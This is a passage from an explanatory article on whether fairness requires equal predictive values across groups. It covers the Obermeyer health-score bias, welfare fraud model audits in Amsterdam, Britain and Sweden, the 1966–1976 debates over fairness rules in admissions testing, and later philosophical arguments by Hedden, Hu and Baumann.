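The remedy is to predict something closer to the real goal. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted cost. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score, since 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked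 at random among people with similar scores.

Patients who see doctors less often collect fewer diagnoses, so a count of chronic conditions probably understates how ill the Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results and found the same pattern, though laboratory results exist only for patients who were tested. An auditor who had used only the outcome the model was trained on would have found almost nothing wrong.

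### Decisions that change the outcome

A school predicts which pupils will drop out and offers tutoring to those it flags. It flags 100 pupils in each of two groups, and 60 of each 100 would drop out without help. In the first group, every flagged pupil gets tutoring, which prevents half of the dropouts. In the second group, none do. The recorded PPV is therefore 30% in the first group and 60% in the second, although the predictions were equally good. NPV is unaffected because no pupil who was predicted to stay got tutoring.

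Acting on predictions can also make them look more accurate than they were. If a lender charges higher interest to people it considers risky, some will default because of the interest.

An auditor has to decide whether the prediction was "will drop out" or "will drop out without help". Under the second meaning, the relevant outcome is missing for everyone who got help, so the methods for unseen outcomes apply. If tutoring never causes a pupil to drop out, the first group's PPV is at least 30%, but the records set no upper limit. Near-random assignment to generous and strict caseworkers can narrow the range, as can a lottery for tutoring, which is easiest to justify when there are too few places for everyone.

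Obermeyer and colleagues faced this problem too, since the programme's extra care could have improved the health of high-scoring patients and made the score look worse than it was. They ran several checks to rule out a large effect. Enrolled patients also made up only 1.3% of their observations, which limits how much the programme could have changed the results.

A tool's owner can avoid the problem by testing the tool before anyone acts on its output. Lighthouse Reports' 2025 account *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city did this with a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Officials ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. Such a test measures the tool at one point in time, and its results may not hold later.

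### Sampling error

Even with perfect records, a PPV from a small sample is uncertain. If two groups have n₁ and n₂ people flagged, the 95% margin of error for the gap between their PPVs is about:

1.96 × √( PPV₁ × (1 − PPV₁) / n₁ + PPV₂ × (1 − PPV₂) / n₂ )

With 100 people flagged in each group and both PPVs near 60%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the PPVs is ±14 points. Reducing it to ±5 takes about 740 flagged people per group, and ±2 takes about 4,600. Because the margin depends on the number of people flagged, a tool that flags 5% of people would need to score nearly 15,000 in each group to reach ±5. For NPV, the margin depends on the number of people predicted negative.

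When groups are small, a non-significant gap in positive predictive value (PPV) is weak evidence of equality, since a true gap of 10 points could easily go undetected with 100 people flagged per group. In very large samples, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses both problems by testing whether a PPV gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. Applied to COMPAS, the method supports a higher PPV for Black men under 25 than for white defendants overall. For several other subgroups, the lower bound on the gap was zero, so the audit could not certify a difference.

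The choice of method can also affect whether a gap is statistically significant. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) reports a significant PPV gap between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, but under the simple formula the gap falls just within the margin of error. When a gap is this close to the threshold, its size is more informative than whether it is significant.

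Checking many subgroups adds false alarms. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) tests a method that searches for subsets of people in which a model errs differently between groups. In one simulated setting with no real error, the method still flagged a subset 9.1% of the time, against a target of 5%.

### A significance test for reoffending models

Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on data from the US National Institute of Justice and tested the gaps between Black and white people. Here "positive" means predicted not to reoffend, the reverse of the usual coding for COMPAS. PPV is therefore the share of people predicted not to reoffend who did not, and NPV is the share of people predicted to reoffend who did.

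| Model | PPV, white minus Black | NPV, white minus Black |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Random forest | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Joshi's one-sided tests can detect only unfairness to Black people. For PPV, that would mean white people with a favourable prediction reoffending more often than Black people with one, a sign that the model was more lenient to white people. All four PPV gaps were in the opposite direction, which Joshi describes as unfair to white people. For NPV, Joshi reports significant gaps in every model except logistic regression.

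Joshi's significance levels are hard to believe. Joshi split the data into 250 parts, predicted each part with a model trained on the rest, and treated the 250 results as a sample. Joshi gives the number of people as 250,000, but the study's tables add up to 25,750. Roughly 4,500 white and 5,000 Black people got the favourable prediction from gradient boosting, so the ordinary formula gives a margin of error of about ±2 points for the PPV gap. Joshi's test statistic of 14 implies a margin of ±0.2. The most likely explanation is that the 250 results were not independent. By the ordinary formula, the 5-point gap is real, but the 1.2-point gaps could easily be chance.

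### Audits of working systems

Independent tests of systems in use are still uncommon. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which uses five years of decisions to audit a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence on how such systems behave once an organisation adopts them.

The Amsterdam investigation is unusually detailed. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the city's original model, except for the last two rows, which can be calculated from the others.

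| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| PPV | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| NPV | 60.0% | 48.2% |
| Base rate | 47.0% | 59.7% |

Flagged Dutch applicants were more likely to be blameless than flagged non-Dutch applicants, but blameless non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than blameless Dutch ones. The gap between the groups was 12 points in NPV and 6 points in PPV.

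Most of the obstacles to measurement appear in this case. The labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled about one in six of the blameless non-Dutch applicants among those flagged as "investigation worthy", and made no other mistakes, the true PPVs would be equal. Neither PPV nor NPV would carry over to everyday applications either, because the base rates are so different. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's existing process flagged about 7% of welfare recipients.

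The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, arguing that a measure based on PPV focused too narrowly on efficiency. Reweighting the training data nearly closed that gap between Western and non-Western applicants but widened the PPV gap. In a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the bias reversed and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also led to more investigations without finding problems much more often, and the city shelved it that November.

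Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. There were 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, according to DWP's July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences in both referrals and their outcomes for every protected characteristic it covered, including age and nationality. With this many advances, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the finding gives little idea of how large they are.

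A watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain later examined the same model. It reported in August 2026 that DWP had shown it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, but that it could not publish the details because they are classified (IMA, 2026). Leaving nationality out does not make predictive values equal, just as leaving race out did not make the health score fair.

Outside auditors depend on someone releasing the data. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused to give Lighthouse Reports the data on a model that scored parents claiming an allowance for caring for sick children. Lighthouse got the same data set from a supervisory agency, which had concluded in 2018 that the model failed on equal treatment (Lighthouse Reports, *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*). The insurance agency disputed that conclusion, but it stopped using a fraud-detection model after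 the data protection authority intervened in 2025 (Computer Weekly, *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*).

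## The same requirement in admissions testing, 1968 to 1976

By 1976, forty years before the COMPAS dispute, American psychologists studying college and job tests had considered requiring equal predictive values and decided against it. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces this work to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination by most employers and by universities that take federal money. Employers and universities both relied on tests, so researchers had to define an unfair test. Here a positive prediction is an offer of a place, the outcome is success in the course or job, and PPV is the share of selected applicants who succeed.

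### Cleary's common regression line

A regression line predicts the average outcome, such as college grades, for each test score. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased against or in favor of a group if the line's predictions for its members are consistently too low or too high. A test is unbiased by this definition if one line fits every group, so that applicants with the same score do equally well on average. She published a journal article on the subject in 1968.

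When the outcome is success or failure, the average outcome at a score is the share of people with that score who succeed. Requiring all groups to share one line, which may be a curve, is then the same as requiring the score to satisfy sufficiency. The rule doesn't cover cut-offs, so it allows the unequal PPVs that can result from applying one cut-off to a calibrated score.

Cleary compared the SAT scores and grades of Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At the two in the east, she found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines. At the third, in the southwest, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, which she counted as a slight bias in their favour. Larger studies later found the same overprediction, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell.

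Employment psychologists reached a similar position. Robert Guion wrote in 1966 that discrimination is unfair when people equally likely to succeed in a job are not equally likely to get it. Einhorn and Bass based cut-offs on this idea in 1971, with the employer choosing the lowest chance of success it will accept and applying it to every group.

### Thorndike, Cole and Linn

In 1971 Robert Thorndike argued that fairness depends on how a college uses a test, and that a common regression line is not enough. His constant ratio rule requires the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in every group. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the selection rates must be in the ratio 5 to 8.

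In *Bias in Selection*, Cole argued that applicants who would succeed if admitted should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. This requires equal true positive rates across groups, which computer scientists now call equality of opportunity.

She objected mainly that the regression rule penalises groups whose success the test predicts badly. In one of her hypothetical cases, 16% of minority applicants could succeed but the rule would admit none of them. Under her own rule, a college whose test predicts a group's success badly has to admit more people from that group to give the capable ones an equal chance, which puts the burden of finding a better test on the college. In the hypothetical case, the share of all selected applicants who succeed falls from 81% under the employers' rule to 75% under hers.

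Linn (1973), in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, stated the requirement that the success rate among selected applicants be the same in every group, which is equal positive predictive value. He was comparing possible rules and did not recommend this one. In a 1976 article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added equal negative predictive value and examined the two requirements together.

| Rule | What must be the same in every group | In the four cells |
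|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Average outcome at each score | Not applicable |
| Thorndike | Number selected divided by number who would succeed | (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) |
| Cole | Chance of selection for those who would succeed | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Linn | Success rate among the selected | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Petersen and Novick's pair | Success rate among the selected, and failure rate among the rejected | TP / (TP + FP) and TN / (TN + FN) |

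Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that such rules conflict. He restated them as correlations between the test score and group membership, which Hutchinson and Mitchell think is exact only if the variables have a joint normal distribution. Suppose success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test score. The correlation between the test score and group membership must then be 0.4 under the regression rule (0.2 / 0.5), 0.2 under Thorndike's rule, and 0.1 under Cole's (0.2 × 0.5). The three values are equal only if the test predicts success perfectly or the groups do not differ in success. His result is an early form of the conflict between sufficiency and separation.

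### The same applicants under each rule

The earlier tables of 600 people, with a PPV and an NPV of 80% in both groups, fail two of these rules.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 300 | 100 |
| Would succeed | 300 | 180 |
| Thorndike's ratio | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chance of selection for those who would succeed | 80% | 44% |
| Success rate among the selected | 80% | 80% |

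Thorndike's ratio is the true positive rate divided by PPV, so if PPV is equal across groups, the selection satisfies either both his rule and Cole's or neither. To satisfy Thorndike's rule, the college would have to select 180 people from the second group instead of 100. To satisfy Cole's, it would have to select 64 more people who would succeed from the 500 it rejected, and only a fifth of those 500 would succeed.

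Cole also worked through a case she considered common in practice, in which one regression line fits both groups. In it, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed. The success rates below, and the row for equal PPV, are calculated from the bell curves she assumed.

| Rule | Places for minority applicants | Places for majority applicants | Success rate, selected minority | Success rate, selected majority |
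|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common regression line | 4 | 96 | 74% | 76% |
| Equal PPV | 3 | 97 | 76% | 76% |
| Thorndike | 13 | 87 | 63% | 77% |
| Equal chance for those who would succeed | 16 | 84 | 61% | 78% |

Of the four criteria, equal PPV gives the minority the fewest places. Under the common cut-off, selected minority applicants succeed slightly less often than selected majority applicants, so equalising PPV means raising the minority cut-off.

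### The argument from converses

Petersen and Novick objected that each rule about selected applicants has an equally plausible converse about rejected applicants, and that the two can require different decisions.

The converse of Thorndike's rule requires the number rejected, divided by the number who would fail, to be the same in every group. Suppose a college has 240 places for two groups of 600 applicants, with base rates of success of 50% and 30%. In the first group, 300 would succeed and 300 would fail, and in the second, 180 would succeed and 420 would fail.

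| | Places for the first group | Places for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Thorndike's rule | 150 | 90 |
| Its converse | 200 | 40 |

Under Thorndike's rule, the college selects half as many people from each group as would succeed. Under the converse rule, it rejects 4/3 as many people from each group as would fail, which means rejecting 400 from one group and 560 from the other. The choice between the rules decides which group gets 50 of the places, and a college that wants places to reflect success has no obvious reason to care less about whether rejections reflect failure. Petersen and Novick showed that when base rates differ, the two rules agree only if the college selects as many people from each group as would succeed, and few colleges have that many places.

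The converse of Cole's rule is that people who would fail should have the same chance of rejection in every group. The two rules conflict when two groups have the same base rate but the test works badly in one of them. The college then has to admit more people from that group than from the other to give capable applicants an equal chance of selection, but reject more people from it to give weak applicants an equal chance of rejection.

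The converse of equal PPV is equal NPV. In the four-band lending example, if the lender changes only group B's cut-off, it must reduce that group's loans from 30 to 15 to equalise PPV, but only to about 27 to equalise NPV. In Cole's case of 100 places, no pair of cut-offs equalises NPV, because at least 41% of the rejected majority applicants would have succeeded, compared with at most 31% of the rejected minority applicants.

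### Whether requiring both equalities escapes it

Requiring both equal PPV and equal NPV answers this form of the objection. Exchanging "selected" with "rejected" and "succeed" with "fail" turns equal PPV into equal NPV and vice versa. The combined requirement is therefore its own converse, so nobody has to decide whether selected or rejected applicants matter more.

Petersen and Novick considered requiring both predictive values to be equal but did not recommend it because, as Hutchinson and Mitchell report, they thought that this and equal error rates both required unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell find a flaw in this reasoning, which is Petersen and Novick's claim that equal error rates require equal base rates. The earlier test with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% at every base rate is a counterexample. Cole's case is nearly one too, because the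 cut-offs that equalise the chance of selection also reject about 91% of those who would fail in each group. The 600-person tables show that equal predictive values don't need equal base rates either.

A better reason for calling the circumstances unusual is that a college with two groups has only two cut-offs to set and must fill a fixed number of places. Cole's method finds the cut-offs by solving two equations, one for the number of places and one for fairness between the groups. These equations determine both cut-offs, so a second equality between the groups could hold only by chance. The college could gain some freedom by using lotteries, or by passing over better applicants within a group as in Benger and Ligett's method, but few admissions officers would want to explain either practice to a rejected applicant.

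Even then, a shortage of places limits the possible results. With 240 places for the two groups of 600, equal predictive values require a PPV above 80%, and the first group gets at least 200 of the places, compared with 150 under Thorndike's rule.

Hutchinson and Mitchell use "converse" for a different exchange, between the prediction and the outcome, which turns sufficiency (equal predictive values) into separation (equal error rates). Equal error rates treat selected and rejected applicants just as evenly as equal predictive values do, and an imperfect test cannot satisfy both pairs of conditions when base rates differ. Petersen and Novick's objection therefore also applies to the choice between the two pairs, which symmetry between selected and rejected applicants can't settle.

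### Maximising expected utility

Petersen and Novick concluded that equality between groups was the wrong target and could even allow the discrimination it was meant to correct. They proposed that a college state how much it values each possible outcome and choose the applicants with the highest expected value. In *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection*, Petersen (1976) developed the idea for colleges that can admit any number of applicants and for those with a fixed number of places. She credits the basic model to Gross and Su (1975) and to her own 1974 work.

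Roach (1984), in *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, a review for the US Air Force, sets out the general procedure in four steps:

1. Estimate the probability of success at each test score.
2. Put a number on how desirable each result is.
3. Multiply each probability by its value and add up the products, which gives the expected utility.
4. Choose the option with the highest expected utility.

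In the simplest version, the value depends only on whether the person passes a set standard. Let G be the gain from selecting someone who succeeds and L the loss from selecting someone who fails, both compared with rejecting them. Selecting someone with a probability p of success is worthwhile if p × G exceeds (1 − p) × L, or:

p > L / (G + L)

If G and L are the same for everyone, the formula gives a single cut-off. If a college places a higher value on successes in a disadvantaged group, the formula gives that group a lower cut-off. Suppose the two groups in the four-band example are applicants to a college that sets L at 1 for everyone, and G at 1 for group A and 3 for group B. The cut-offs are 50% and 25%, so the college admits 60 people from each group. PPV is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. This is unfair by the standard of equal PPV, but the values of G are explicit, so anyone who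 objects can dispute them. If the number of places is fixed, the college admits applicants in order of expected value until the places run out.

Darlington had made a similar proposal in 1971, using a number k to represent how much predicted performance a college would give up to admit a minority applicant. With k set at half a point, minority applicants get 20 of the 100 places in Cole's example. Cole thought the method risked neglecting actual performance, since a place is little benefit to someone who then fails.

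The approach makes disagreement about values explicit but does not resolve it or specify who should choose the numbers. Novick and Petersen saw high social utility in equalising opportunity and reducing disadvantage. Another college could set G equal for everyone and claim to be following the same method. In hiring, the 1991 ban on group-specific cut-offs for employment tests now rules out Novick and Petersen's kind of choice, whatever the employer's values.

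Utility models were also difficult to use in practice. Roach counts sixteen proposed for personnel selection since 1939 and identifies cost estimation as a weak point of the one he considers most important. In 1967, Guion saw little sign that the leading book on the subject had affected how employers chose people.

### Why the work faded

The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its whole spring 1976 issue to fair selection, including Petersen and Novick's article. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on numerical definitions of test fairness then seems to have stopped. The rules conflicted, and nobody had a statistical reason to prefer one. Linn wrote in 1976 that values were implicit in the models and needed explicit treatment. In 2001, Cole said that three decades of research had not produced an analysis that unequivocally showed a test to be fair or unfair, and that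 the profession and the public often disagreed about what fairness was.

American courts and regulators instead compared selection rates between groups. *Test fairness* (Camilli, 2006) explains that the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* opened employers to disparate-impact challenges. The usual warning sign became a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's. In the 600-person tables, the second group's selection rate is only a third of the first group's, so an employer whose test had equal predictive values would still have had to show that the test was related to the job.

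Race norming spread through public employment offices from 1981 without public debate, until Congress banned it in 1991. None of the psychologists' definitions of fairness determined whether it was used.

Researchers in testing began instead to look for bias in individual questions. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman defined a question as unbiased if people of the same ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. Test makers could check this with their own data, without waiting years for grades or arguing about whether grades were fair. They still use the method, usually with the total test score as the measure of ability, so it can find a question that is out of line with the rest but will miss a bias that affects every question equally.

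## Arguments over whether fairness requires equal predictive values

Since the COMPAS dispute, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have reopened the question that psychologists dropped in 1976. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) describes the philosophers' findings as broadly negative, in that few of the proposed statistical criteria could be necessary for fairness and none is enough to establish it.

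### The same label, the same belief

Northpointe defended COMPAS by pointing out that its labels were right about equally often for Black and white defendants. In general form, the argument runs:

1. A judge, lender or doctor acts on a prediction without knowing the outcome.
2. The same prediction should therefore justify the same belief about everyone who receives it, whatever their group.
3. For someone who sees only a yes/no label, PPV is the degree of belief that a positive label justifies, and NPV is the degree of belief that a negative label justifies.
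4. So PPV and NPV should be equal across groups.

Hu quotes the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who phrases the decision-maker's question as "Given this evidence... what should I believe?" Many authors say that a fair score must "mean the same thing" for every group. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, prefers to say that it must have the same evidential value, and he treats equal PPV and equal NPV as the versions of calibration within groups that apply to yes/no predictions.

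The third premise limits the argument to people who see only the label. A judge who sees a score from 1 to 10 can base her belief on the score. If the score is calibrated within groups, it satisfies the second premise, even though a label made from it may have unequal predictive values. The argument therefore supports calibration of whatever the decision-maker sees, and it supports equal predictive values only when she sees just a label.

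"Evidential value" can also mean either the strength of the evidence a label provides or the belief a person ends up with after seeing the label. In the earlier tables, a positive result was equally strong evidence in every group, but its PPV was 80% in one group and 63% in another. Someone who wants a label to be equally strong evidence for everyone could ask for equal likelihood ratios instead of equal predictive values, and equal error rates guarantee equal likelihood ratios. The argument depends on the second meaning, which matters because people act on what they believe.

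### A reason to treat the same label differently

Suppose 70% of the men labeled "high risk" reoffend but only 40% of the women with that label do, and a judge wants to detain only people who are more likely than not to reoffend. If she may consider sex, she will detain the men with the label and release the women. If she may not, she will also detain women who have a 40% chance of reoffending, which breaks her own standard. With unequal predictive values, she must either treat the same label differently for men and women or apply different standards of proof without saying so. Pleiss and colleagues, whom Hu quotes, were concerned about differing treatment of the same label when they warned that a miscalibrated tool could encourage judges to take race into account.

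This only works if the gap affects the decision. In the four-band example, 80% of group A's borrowers and 70% of group B's repay, but a lender who wants at least a 50% chance of repayment has no reason to treat accepted applicants differently. The gap would matter if only one group's repayment rate met the lender's minimum, or if the lender were also choosing the size of each loan.

Hu raises a more general objection, which concerns calibrated scores but also applies to labels. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a label can be equally reliable across one division of people but not another. In this invented example, the label is right for 60% of each race.

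| People labelled high risk | Men who reoffend | Women who reoffend | All who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 52 of 80 (65%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 60 of 100 |
| Black | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 60 of 100 |

A judge who concludes that the label "means 60%" for a particular white woman is assuming that white people are the right group to look at. Among white women with the label, the figure is 40%, and it would change again if the judge considered age. A person belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and something has to determine which frequency applies to them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu argues that people who appeal to "same meaning" assume an answer without defending it, and that the answer is probably wrong. Adding "on average" doesn't help, since the average is still taken over a class that somebody chose.

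A designer also cannot avoid the problem by equalising predictive values across every possible group, because only a perfect predictor would meet that requirement. Hu notes that for any imperfect predictor, we can define a group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong, and the predictor will fail for that group.

A defender could reply that the argument was about race rather than anyone's true probability, and that equal predictive values ensure that learning a defendant's race adds nothing to the label. But the table counts against that reply too, because judges also know the defendant's sex. Among men with the label, 65% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants reoffend, and among women the rates are 40% and 50%, so race is informative to a judge who knows both the label and the defendant's sex. Equal predictive values across races remove the incentive to consider race only for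 someone who knows nothing about the person except the label.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that in hiring, we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. An employer's impressions from interviews probably predict performance better for some groups of applicants than for others, and few people would call the employer unfair for that reason alone. But this argument relies on an intuition that applicants from a group the interviewers consistently underrate may not share.

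### Paying the same price for insurance

The requirement has a firmer basis in private insurance. *Algorithmic Fairness, Risk, and the Dominant Protective Agency* (2023), a short commentary, discusses Baumann and Loi's argument that sufficiency is a morally defensible measure of group fairness for insurers. In this setting, the premium serves as the prediction and the customer's claims are the outcome.

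An insurance customer buys a promise to pay for future losses, and that promise is worth the amount the insurer can expect to pay. People who pay the same premium should therefore get promises of the same average value, whatever their group. Suppose men and women both pay $800 a year, and the insurer pays out an average of $700 to the men and $350 to the women. The men get twice as much cover for the same money. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who charges women more than men for bread.

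Baumann and Loi reject the other two main fairness criteria for private insurance. Equal average premiums would make the lower-risk group subsidise the higher-risk one, and members of the lower-risk group could decline to buy. Equal premiums among people with the same actual claims would defeat the purpose of insurance, under which a careful driver who has an accident pays no more for that year's cover than one who doesn't. Charging each person for exactly their own risk might be fairer still, but an insurer can only estimate the risk of a class of similar people, so the reference class problem arises here too. Baumann and Loi accept that someone has to choose, on moral grounds, which groups to compare.

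The argument applies only to exchanges. A defendant buys nothing from the court, so the argument doesn't support Northpointe. It also doesn't apply to insurance meant to share risk between the healthy and the sick, such as public health insurance.

### What the requirement assumes about people's claims

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, set out the moral assumptions behind each statistical criterion. They ask how much a decision benefits or harms a person, which groups to compare, which people have equal claims to the benefit, and what pattern the benefits should follow. Equal PPV follows if:

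- among people who get the positive decision, the benefit depends on whether they have the outcome, and by the same amount in every group;
- everyone who gets the positive decision has an equal claim to benefit;
- fairness means equal average benefit across groups.

If the same assumptions hold for people who get the negative decision, fairness also requires equal negative predictive values. An argument for equal true positive rates needs a different second assumption, that the people with equal claims are those who have the outcome, such as everyone who would repay a loan.

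The second assumption is natural in insurance, because people who paid the same premium paid for the same thing, but it is much less natural in lending. The requirement compares a woman who was refused a loan she would have repaid only with other people the lender refused, although her complaint is that the lender should not have refused her.

The third assumption is open to the levelling-down objection, that equality can leave every group worse off. This happened in the four-band example, where equalising both predictive values cut the number of loans to both groups. Baumann and colleagues suggest other patterns, such as maximising the average benefit of the worst-off group, a principle they trace to the philosopher John Rawls. If the benefit is getting a loan you can repay, the single cut-off does better by that standard than the rule with equal predictive values.

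### Hedden's coins

Hedden tries to show that equal predictive values are not necessary for fairness by describing a plainly fair predictor that lacks them. Each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on each label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

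| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| PPV | 75% (9 of 12) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| NPV | 87.5% (7 of 8) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Hedden argues that if a criterion is necessary for fairness, every perfectly fair predictor meets it. He holds that this predictor is perfectly fair because it uses only the relevant fact about each person, and that fact neither depends on the person's room nor serves as a proxy for it. It is also the best possible predictor. Yet it violates equal PPV and equal NPV, so he concludes that neither is necessary for fairness. It also violates the error-rate criteria. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, only calibration within groups is certain to hold.

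The cause is the difference in spread described earlier for groups with the same base rate. Room A has mostly clear cases, and room B has only close ones. Nobody in room B has a coin with more than a 0.6 chance of heads, so no rule could give that room a PPV above 60%. Matching room B's predictive values would therefore require making the predictor worse for room A, by predicting tails for some people with 0.75 coins and heads for some with 0.125 coins. This would cut accuracy in room A from 80% to 60% without improving the prediction for anyone in room B.

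Hedden considers the objection that nothing in his example can be unfair because no one acts on the predictions. He replies that this concedes his point, since it grants that the predictor is fair. He adds that beliefs alone can wrong people, as when someone assumes from base rates that a Black guest at a club is a member of staff. He also argues that if we attached payments to the predictions, some people would do better than others, but not because of which room they were in.

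His claim is also weaker than readers sometimes suppose. Unequal predictive values may still be some evidence of unfairness, for example a sign that the predictor relies on group membership. The strength of that evidence depends on how many clear and unclear cases each group has.

### People and coins

The main reply, *People are not coins* (Viganò, Heitz and colleagues, 2022), rejects the comparison between people and coins. It distinguishes predictions based on data about one person from predictions about a person based on data from similar people. The label on a coin is a fact about that coin, but a lender has no such fact about an applicant, so it estimates her chance of repaying from what other people did. The researchers argue that a criterion that is unnecessary for the first kind of prediction may still be necessary for the second, which includes most predictions in data science.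 In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they accept that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system, but say they might be necessary for some of the most widely used ones.

Hedden's paper partly answers this. Suppose an algorithm predicts any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and its scores match the true probabilities for the people who receive them. If those people are randomly assigned to two rooms, the predictive values can differ between the rooms, but the algorithm hasn't treated anyone unfairly because of their room. This version doesn't need coins, and the algorithm could have learned its scores from other people's records.

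The coin case still uses rooms as its groups, and rooms differ from races. Hedden agrees that race and gender are partly socially constructed, have been grounds for oppression, and influence the facts that predictors use. Baumann and colleagues count a group as relevant to fairness only if membership plausibly has some causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. By that definition, the rooms are not relevant groups, so the coin case provides no evidence about groups that are.

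The coin case therefore does not refute the narrower claim that equal predictive values are necessary when the groups are races or sexes. That claim still needs its own argument, because the same mechanism operates among people. If one group of borrowers has more clear cases than another, their predictive values will differ under a single cut-off whether or not anyone has oppressed either group. A person who thinks the gap is unfair only when oppression caused it is objecting to the oppression, which PPV does not measure.

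Hu's objection applies directly to calibration, the criterion Hedden keeps. Calibration can also conflict with the common view that a fair predictor should ignore group membership. Hedden imagines unlabeled coins, where all we know is that everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. Only a predictor that uses the room is calibrated. If forced to choose, Hedden would give up the rule against using group membership rather than calibration.

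### Cut-offs, costs and lotteries

Whether a predictor has equal predictive values across groups can also change while the predictor stays the same. This happened in the COMPAS data when Baumann, Hannák and Heitz changed the weights given to false positives and false negatives. Chouldechova accordingly defines equal PPV only at a stated cut-off. If a fair tool must treat groups fairly whoever uses it, equal predictive values cannot be part of its fairness, because the cut-off depends on how each user weighs the two errors.

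A defender can reasonably accept this and say that the requirement applies to decisions. But the defender then has to concede that the maker of a score can't call it fair because its predictive values are equal, and that a court that changed its cut-off would have to check again. Hedden similarly argues that whether a violation hurts a group depends on what the predictions lead to, since the same prediction can lead to jail in one place and help in another.

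When a calibrated score gives groups unequal predictive values, equalising them usually requires separate cut-offs or lotteries for each group, and sometimes means selecting someone over a higher-scoring member of the same group. Critics can argue that fairness cannot require treating people with the same estimated risk differently because of their group. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, reports cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off, and questions whether such interventions are appropriate.

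This objection is strong against the view that equal predictive values settle whether a classifier is fair, but weaker against the view that they are one consideration among several, since different demands of fairness can conflict. There may also be a better way to meet the requirement, such as collecting information that helps predict the outcome in the group with more unclear cases. This is impossible for the coins, whose labels already give the true chances.

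### Passing by ignoring information

Equal predictive values would not be enough to make a classifier fair, even if they were necessary. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, in which American lenders refused loans by neighbourhood to exclude Black borrowers. A lender can discriminate and still meet the requirement by basing its decisions on neighbourhood alone and ignoring each applicant's income and credit history.

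In a hypothetical city, 80% of loan applicants from the north and 40% of those from the south would repay, and these rates are the same for groups A and B. Of 100 applicants in each group, 80 from group A and 20 from group B live in the north. The lender accepts everyone from the north and no one from the south. If it checked income records, it would find that half of the southern applicants in each group have a 70% chance of repaying and the other half have a 10% chance.

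| | Loans to A | Loans to B | PPV in A and B | NPV in A and B | Creditworthy applicants in B who get a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses neighbourhood only | 80 | 20 | 80% and 80% | 60% and 60% | 33% |
| Also uses income | 90 | 60 | 79% and 73% | 90% and 90% | 92% |

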